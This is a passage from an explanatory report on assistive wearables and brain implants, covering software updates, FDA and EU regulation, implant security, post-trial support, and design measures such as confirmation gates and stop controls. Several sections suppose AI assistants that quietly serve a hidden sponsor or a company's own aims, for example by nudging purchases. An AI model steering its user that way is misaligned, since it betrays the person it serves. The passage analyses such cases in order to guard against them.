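A maker can also keep a device running but change what it does. Many implants have a small processor that runs a program with adjustable settings. A clinician can use a programming device to send new settings or a new program by radio, changing how the implant behaves without replacing its electrodes or battery. Clinicians in the ADAPT-PD trial used this method to move patients from continuous to adaptive stimulation. Speech implants can be even easier to change because much of their software runs on a computer outside the body.

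Updates carry their own risks. In 2017 Abbott offered new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States to close a security flaw. The update took about three minutes in a clinic, during which the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003% chance that a device would stop working completely. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would have failed if every patient had accepted the update.

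In the United States, the FDA must normally approve a change that affects the safety or effectiveness of a high-risk implant before the maker introduces it. Since 2022 the law has allowed an exception for changes the FDA has approved in advance, under what it calls a predetermined change control plan. Guidance that the FDA completed in December 2024 explains what a plan for AI software should contain:

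- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing each one, including the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

A maker can then retrain its algorithm within those limits without a new application. The guidance recommends that makers use the labelling to tell users that the device has such a plan and to describe changes as they happen. The FDA can require notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. None of this gives patients a general right to consent to each update. Participants in a clinical trial have stronger protection, because an ethics board must review significant changes to the study and researchers may have to ask for consent again.

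The quality of a plan depends on what it measures. For example, a speech-implant company could keep a promise that no update would raise the word error rate, yet release an update that makes the remaining errors harder for listeners to spot.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an independent assessor called a notified body must approve significant changes to a high-risk implant. Patients must receive information about the implant's expected lifetime and any follow-up it needs, but the regulation doesn't require their consent to each software update. National laws on medical treatment may require consent when an update changes a patient's therapy.

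The EU's AI Act will add duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. Under the revised dates reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), these duties apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. As with the American plans, a system that keeps learning will not need a new assessment for changes that its maker specified in the original one.

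The Act also requires a way to interrupt a high-risk system safely, but it gives that power to the person overseeing the system, who could be a clinician rather than the patient. Some implants may not be covered by these requirements, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Adaptive DBS with fixed thresholds, for example, might not count as AI.

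### Locking out attackers, and everyone else

An unauthorized person might be able to control an implant that accepts commands by radio. In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues showed in a laboratory that they could read data from a defibrillator, change its settings and make it deliver a shock. Their equipment was close to the device, and no patient was involved. Researchers have since found weaknesses in other cardiac devices and in insulin pumps, and several of these weaknesses led to official warnings or recalls.

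When the FDA warned about Abbott's pacemakers in 2017 and some older Medtronic insulin pumps in 2019, it said it knew of no patient harmed by an attack. No confirmed case appears to have become public since then. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an implant may keep no record that would distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault. For most patients, the risk from an attack is still much smaller than the risk of going without treatment.

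Since 2023, American law has required makers of new connected medical devices to plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The plan is of little use once the company has closed, because nobody is left to write the fixes.

Better security can also keep out people who ought to have access. A security weakness in older insulin pumps let people with diabetes control them from their own software, and some used it to build automated insulin delivery systems before companies sold any. A secure pump would have protected them from strangers but stopped them from improving their treatment this way.

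If a patient collapses abroad, a doctor may need to read or stop an implant whose access key is in a clinic thousands of miles away. Keeping the key on a bracelet would help, but the patient could lose it, and some people don't want to advertise an illness. The magnet that suspends a defibrillator's shocks is a reasonable compromise. It needs no password, but it works only within a few centimetres and allows only a limited change. This approach suits deep brain stimulation less well, because stopping the current can itself cause an emergency.

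### Who should pay when a trial or a company ends?

At the end of a trial, researchers can leave an implant in place but inactive, keep it running with continued care, or remove it. Many of the ethicists whose work Vooijs and colleagues reviewed think researchers have a duty not to abandon people who accepted brain surgery for a study. The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, requires sponsors and researchers to arrange care in advance for participants who still need a treatment that the trial found beneficial and reasonably safe, unless an ethics committee approves an exception.

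The main objection to requiring lifelong care for trial participants is cost. Some researchers could not afford to run a trial under that requirement, and future patients would lose treatments that might have helped them. For the same reason, some ethicists would not oblige researchers to pay for removing an implant if the expense threatened their work. Participants may then have to pay, since insurers usually don't cover experimental implants.

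A rough calculation suggests that removal should be treated differently from lifelong support because it would cost much less. At $12,729 each, removing implants from 60 people would cost about $764,000, or 5% to 8% of the $10 million to $15 million that Cortigent's new parent hopes to raise. An implant like Orion might cost more to remove than a DBS device, but a sponsor could reasonably set aside a sum of this size before the first operation. If support cost a hypothetical $10,000 per person per year, supporting the same 60 people for 20 years would cost $12 million, which could use up all the money raised.

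A small company can't fund lifetime support alone, and Doerr pointed out that a promise of such support lasts only as long as the company making it. Several companies could pay into a shared insurance fund, or public research funders could contribute, since the knowledge gained benefits people outside the company. At a minimum, researchers should tell volunteers how many years of support are already funded.

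Another proposal is to require makers to deposit their designs, software and access keys with a third party, which would release them if support ended. Doerr's doctors could then have looked up whether a scan was safe, and another company could have made processing units. Shared standards would also help. Pacemaker manufacturers agreed on common connectors decades ago, so a surgeon can often attach one company's new pacemaker to another's existing wires.

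Makers object that releasing their designs could expose trade secrets or help attackers, and that they might be blamed for someone else's faulty repair. Waiting until support ends would answer much of the first objection. The harder problem is that, however good the documents, few companies would set up production for 350 customers unless someone paid them to.

Lawmakers have begun to require companies to maintain their devices, but the rules have gaps. Since January 2025, medical device makers in the EU have had to give six months' notice, except in exceptional circumstances, before they stop supplying a device if this could cause serious harm. They must notify regulators and the hospitals or doctors they supply, but the rule does not require them to notify patients. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from December 2027, will generally require at least five years of security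 updates for connected consumer products. It would cover products like the AI Pin, but it would not require a maker to keep its servers running.

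## Which design measures keep the device on the user's side?

Even if a law keeps a device running, the device can still serve someone else's interests. Designers can act earlier by limiting when a device works and how much it does without the user's approval, and by making it easy to stop. No single measure addresses every cause of goal mismatch. A stop button helps someone whose muscle stimulator has misread her intention, but it does little about an assistant with a hidden sponsor, because a wearer who doesn't know about the sponsor has no reason to press it.

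### Help for one task at a time

*The Pen*, by Yonatan Tussa and Andy Heredia, describes a device that limits help to a single task, an approach they call episodic assistance. The device looks like a pen and sits behind the ear. The user puts it on to assemble furniture, for example, and takes it off afterwards. A press takes a photo, and a longer press lets the user ask a question, which the device answers aloud.

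Three boundaries mark an episode:

- The physical boundary is putting the device on and taking it off.
- The interactional boundary is the deliberate press that starts a photo or a question.
- The perceptual boundary is the vibration that tells the user what state the device is in.

Six people aged 18 to 53 tried the device while reading and brainstorming at a whiteboard, in sessions of 12 to 30 minutes. Tussa and Heredia told them to treat putting it on as the start of an episode, but this did not settle when an episode began, and one participant said the device became active only when pressed. Taking the device off was a relief.

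The deliberate press had drawbacks. Photos sometimes took several attempts, and sensing failures made people stop what they were doing. Participants were also uncomfortable using the device around others, who might overhear them or object to the camera. Some wanted the device to be more proactive, which would weaken the limit that made them feel in control.

Limited sessions mainly reduce mistakes about what the user wants, because a device in a pocket can't do what the Bee wristband did and comment on an overheard remark. They also give a sponsor fewer chances to influence the wearer, but they don't change what the assistant optimises while it is on. The wearer loses help she didn't know to ask for, such as Bee's useful reminder to book movers. The study had no always-on device for comparison and no session longer than half an hour, so it can't show whether people would keep taking the device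 off after months of use.

Apple's Live Rewind also depends on a press, but the watch must already be holding the previous 15 seconds of speech to show them. Apple says an isolated part of the chip processes the audio and then deletes it, and that the text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. The press therefore limits what the wearer can read but doesn't stop the microphone from picking up speech.

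Siri Recap, a companion feature, takes notes on conversations throughout the day. Wearers choose to turn it on and can limit it to certain times or places, such as work. The watch notifies them when a schedule starts or stops it. Apple describes no equivalent of Live Rewind's chime for people nearby. Fortuna (2026), in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, respects the engineering but thinks no chip design can solve the whole problem. According to Engadget's *Apple's latest watchOS 27 beta enables Siri Recap and Live Rewind*, both features are in testing and will initially be available only in English and not in the EU.

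### When should a device ask first?

Someone who speaks through an implant can't take it off between sentences, so a designer has to decide how much help to give with each one. Nagarajan proposes a gate that makes this choice:

mode = π(E, U, S, F, G)

E is the strength of the evidence in the decoded signal, and U is the uncertainty, including signs that the signal has changed. S is what is at stake, F is the user's state, such as fatigue, and G is the set of goals the user or a clinician has chosen. The rule π uses these to select one of three modes. In fast mode, the software completes a word or smooths a movement without asking. In guarded mode, it might show ranked alternatives or ask for a quick confirmation. In slow mode, it requires explicit confirmation, leaves the effort to the user, calls in a clinician or does nothing.

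Nagarajan does not specify π. One simple rule would be to ask whenever the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the burden of asking. Suppose confirming a request takes three seconds, undoing a mistake takes ten, and the user's implant decodes "turn on the fan" with 95% confidence. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 seconds, so the gate should choose fast mode. At 60% confidence, the expected loss would be four seconds, so the gate should offer the most likely alternatives.

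Now suppose the implant decodes "cancel my operation", also with 95% confidence. Correcting an error might take an hour of phone calls, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 3,600 = 180 seconds. The gate should choose slow mode, even though the evidence is as strong as it was for the fan.

This arithmetic assumes that the software's confidence is accurate, which it often isn't. The gate also has to estimate the stakes from the decoded words, which may be wrong. If the user tried to cancel the operation and the decoder produced "cancel my taxi", a gate that checked only the top candidate would rate the stakes as low. Basing the estimate on the most serious plausible candidate would be safer.

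Fatigue is harder to handle. Nagarajan lists it as a reason to switch to safer modes, because tired users produce poorer signals, but also lists reduced fatigue as a benefit of fast help. Confirmations are themselves tiring. Adding a three-second confirmation to each of Casey Harrell's 183,060 sentences at home would have taken about 150 hours. A user who sees 19 correct sentences for every wrong one may also start confirming them without reading.

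Confirmation works better through a channel separate from the speech decoder, such as the eye control that Harrell can use to correct sentences, because a decoder that misread the sentence could also misread the "yes". *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* recommends a "go" signal that separates speech the user wants to send from other inner speech. The signal could be an imagined password.

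The gate mainly addresses cases where the device misjudges the user's intentions. It could also counter neuroadaptive overfitting if G includes the user's lasting aims. It does not protect the user from a company that writes π for its own benefit, for example by classifying purchases from its own shop as low-stakes.

Nobody has yet tested the gate. The nearest evidence comes from *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), which compared three fixed levels of help. Thirty healthy adults used eye movements and brain signals recorded from the scalp to control robots in a simulated kitchen. At the lowest level, they steered the robot and commanded each action. At the middle level, they picked a destination and the robot drove there. At the highest, they chose only a food or drink.

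Participants rated full automation best for workload, ease and speed. The lowest level of automation scored worst for sense of agency, even though it gave users the most to do. A likely reason is that a noisy decoder had more chances to misread their commands. Users at this level also had to repeat the command after every failed grasp, whereas under full automation the robot kept trying by itself. The ratings therefore reflect how each system handled failure as well as how much control users had.

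Other users have wanted less automation. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which people preferred more control even though a highly autonomous system could outperform them. Users should therefore be able to set the gate's defaults.

### A stop that the user can reach

The home robot in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) has a stop button on its head for a researcher or carer to press, and its motors stop when they meet too much resistance. During the study, a steering error brought the arm into contact with the user's torso, without injuring them. A stop button that someone else has to press gives little independence to a user alone with the robot.

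To stop a device, the user needs a signal they can still give during the task. A voice command works when the user's hands are full, but not in a loud workshop or when the user can speak only through the implant that has malfunctioned. In the kitchen study, participants could clench their jaw to cancel a chosen action at any time before the robot began it. That suits healthy participants, but many of the system's intended users have ALS, which can weaken the jaw. When the user's attention is elsewhere, the best design may be one that stops without any action from the user. A device can wait for a new signal before each stage, as one drinking exoskeleton does, although the user then has to keep signalling.

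Designers also have to decide whose command wins. *AVD* (2026) sets out a clear order for a wheelchair that a remote operator can drive. The wheelchair isn't a worn device, but the problem is the same:

1. An emergency button, within reach of the occupant or an attendant, overrides everything else and stays engaged until someone releases it.
2. Sensors on the chair can stop it when an obstacle is less than 50 cm ahead, but they can never start or steer it.
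3. The occupant's joystick overrides the remote operator at once and for a set period afterwards.

Under this order, a sensor fault can strand the occupant but can't drive her anywhere. The button bypasses the main controller and the radio link, so it also helps if an attacker has taken over either one. However, the prototype has no separate switch to cut power to the motors, so the button depends on a working safety controller. An occupant who can't release the button herself would also have to wait for help after pressing it.

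Stopping a device can be dangerous too. A powered leg brace that goes limp on a staircase could cause a fall, so stopping it safely might require locking the knee or lowering the wearer slowly. *FlexGuard* (2025), which concerns wearables for strength training, suggests a way to avoid part of this problem. A device can guide the arms along the right path in a bench press without lifting any of the weight. If the guidance stops, the load on the trainee doesn't increase. This doesn't help people who need the device to supply strength they lack.

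Mueller and colleagues recommend a kill switch for every system that controls the body, but recognise that other people may decide whether the user can press it. They discuss a device that moves office workers' hands off the keyboard to make them take breaks. An employer could override the breaks before a deadline, or workers could feel pressure to switch the device off. Workers therefore need workplace rules to protect them from their employer, as well as a stop control to protect them from the device.

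### Withdrawing help gradually

A patient recovering from a leg injury may want an exoskeleton to help her today but also want to walk without it by summer. These wishes conflict, and the number of steps she completes is a poor measure of her recovery. Designers can make the device reduce its help in stages, since a sudden change could cause discomfort or injury.

Suppose a patient's exoskeleton supplies 60% of the force she needs. She and her physiotherapist agree to cut this by five percentage points a week, which would bring it to zero in 12 weeks. Each week she walks a short distance without help, and if she does worse than the week before, they postpone the cut. She can also restore the previous level at any time.

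The user's agreement matters because software that reduces support for her own good still overrides her, as Mueller and colleagues point out. A schedule she has accepted and can pause is easier to defend than one the software chooses. It makes her somewhat less comfortable and requires a therapist's time, and she may pause it so often that she never finishes.

A device should also take control more slowly than it gives it back. *FlexGuard* recommends increasing assistance gradually so that it doesn't unexpectedly become full control, while Mueller and colleagues want users to be able to regain full control immediately in an emergency. If a movement is too uncertain to interpret, *FlexGuard* recommends that the device stop guiding it and leave the decision to the trainee, a trainer or a clinician. Neither paper tests these recommendations against an alternative.

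### Showing what comes next

Handover is safer if the device is legible, meaning the user can see or feel what it is about to do. A stimulator might tingle over a muscle before contracting it, and an exoskeleton might vibrate on the side that it will push. The user can then catch a misjudged intention before the device acts on it. Natividad and Yeow go further, proposing as a design principle that wearers must be able to understand, shape, consent to and override assistance. They do not claim that current devices meet this principle.

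The warning has to come early enough for the user to stop the movement. People take about a quarter of a second to react to a light, so a tingle 100 milliseconds before a contraction would tell the user what was coming without letting her refuse it. It might also make her feel more in control than she is. In Wegner's experiment with the borrowed arms, people felt more control over movements they couldn't influence when they heard an announcement first. Designers should therefore measure how often users manage to stop an unwanted movement after a warning, as well as how much control they feel.

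Legibility also conflicts with smoothness. Mueller and colleagues want transitions between human and machine control to be seamless, but they also want users to remain aware of them. A worker whose exoskeleton helps too smoothly may gradually lift heavier loads without noticing how much the suit is carrying. But if the suit announced every small correction, the alerts would soon become tiresome and the worker might ignore them all. It seems reasonable to signal only transfers of control and movements that are hard to reverse.

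### Loyalty that a user can check

The measures described so far mostly help a device serve its user better when the company behind it already intends that. Other measures matter more when the company has aims of its own, and a wearer can verify some of these for herself more fully than others.

| Measure | What the wearer can check | What she must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Local processing | Whether a feature works with the network off | Whether the device uploads data later |
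| Choice of provider | Whether she can switch and take her data with her | Whether the new provider has sponsors too |
| Disclosure of paid suggestions | Whether labels appear | Whether unlabelled suggestions are unpaid |
| Her own objectives and limits | Whether the device breaks a limit that she can see or count | Whether it serves her within those limits |

Local processing keeps recordings away from a company's staff and from anyone who breaks into its servers. Apple uses it for part of Siri Recap. The phone transcribes and condenses a conversation, then sends the condensed text to Apple's servers for the final summary. Apple says in its account of its privacy features that independent experts can inspect the software on those servers. This is better than a promise alone, but the wearer still has to rely on the experts. Local processing also does not determine whose aims the software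 serves. A model running entirely on a watch could still recommend a sponsor's café. A model small enough to run there may also give worse answers.

If a wearer could choose her assistant's provider, she could replace the assistant and keep her glasses. This would give the company a reason to serve her well, particularly if she can't easily give up the hardware. A user could also replace a speech implant's language model without surgery, but someone would have to test each combination of implant and model for safety, and the user might have to get used to a new system. Switching helps only if the user has noticed a problem or a rival offers proof that it is more loyal.

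Disclosure would barely burden the wearer, since an earpiece could say "paid suggestion" in about a second. But it may achieve little, since labels did little to make the chatbot in Salvi's bookshop experiment less persuasive.

The most promising measure may be to let users set limits along with objectives. A wearer could ask her assistant to help her spend less on lunch, make no more than two suggestions a day and never pay for anything without asking. She can notice a third suggestion more easily than she can tell whether a suggestion serves her budget or a sponsor. Limits also contain the damage from other causes of mismatch, including an attack if the hardware enforces them. Her instructions could expire after a month, so that the assistant asks again in case her wishes have changed. Setting all this up takes effort, however, and nobody can foresee every limit they will want.

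Makers and clinicians will still need to set limits where a mistake could be dangerous. The MiniMed 780G insulin pump, for example, lets users lower their glucose target only to a set minimum. This kind of arrangement respects the user's priorities, provided the maker explains the limit and a clinician can reconsider it.

### Testing what a speed score misses

Suppose the maker of a speech implant reports that a new language model has doubled the implant's speed. To isolate the model's effect on the user's meaning, researchers can record her brain activity once and run the same decoded signal through several versions of the software. Nagarajan suggests comparing the decoder alone, the decoder with sentence completion, and the decoder with completion that accounts for uncertainty. The user reads the sentences without knowing which version produced them and says which ones express what she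 meant.

A replay can't show how often she would override the software, and in live use she would adapt to each version, so her brain signals would change. Researchers therefore need live sessions as well, with the versions in random order. The results for every 100 sentences might look like this invented example:

| Version | Words per minute | First outputs she accepts as her own | Outputs she overrides | Wrong outputs left standing |
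|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone | 30 | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| With completion | 60 | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| With cautious completion | 50 | 90 | 6 | 4 |

Completion is fastest and has the fewest overrides, but the user corrects only five of its 25 wrong sentences, perhaps because the voice has already spoken them or because she is tired. A company could present the low number of overrides as a sign of satisfaction. If all the sentences are the same length and only accepted ones count, completion and cautious completion tie at 45 words per minute. The choice then depends on how much harm a wrong sentence does, because completion leaves five times as many uncorrected.

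Authorship ratings also have weaknesses. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the researchers could confirm what a speech-implant user had meant for only 925 of 1,189 conversational sentences, even after asking him, considering the context and examining the decoded sounds. Mueller and colleagues note that asking people questions during use can distract them, and that asking afterwards relies on their memory. Asking about a random sample of sentences soon after the user produces them would be a workable compromise.

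Speed tests also leave out the times when the user wants the device to do nothing. *Classifying motion states from neural activity of non-human primates for brain-computer interfaces* explains that the brain never falls silent, so a decoder can move a cursor erratically while its user is idle. *Don’t put words in my mouth* (Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in speech decoders trained on syllables that five epilepsy patients had spoken or mouthed. Even decoders that detected those syllables very reliably could produce false output when the patients only listened to someone else. A classifier could distinguish listening from speaking and rest with high accuracy, so designers may be able to fix this, but they would first have to include listening in their tests.

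In rehabilitation, researchers also need to test people without the device's help. Suppose two groups of stroke patients each start with four successful grasps in ten attempts. After six weeks with a glove that helps a great deal, one group succeeds nine times in ten with the glove but still only four times without it. The other group, whose glove helps less, succeeds seven times with it and six times without. The first device scores higher when patients are tested with the glove on, although only the second group has regained any movement.

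This test makes sense only if the user hopes to manage without the device. For someone with ALS, taking away a speech implant would mostly measure the progress of the disease and leave them unable to talk during the test. Researchers can instead switch off the language model's completions for a short, agreed period and leave the decoder running. They can then check whether the user's own choice of words has changed since the assistance began.
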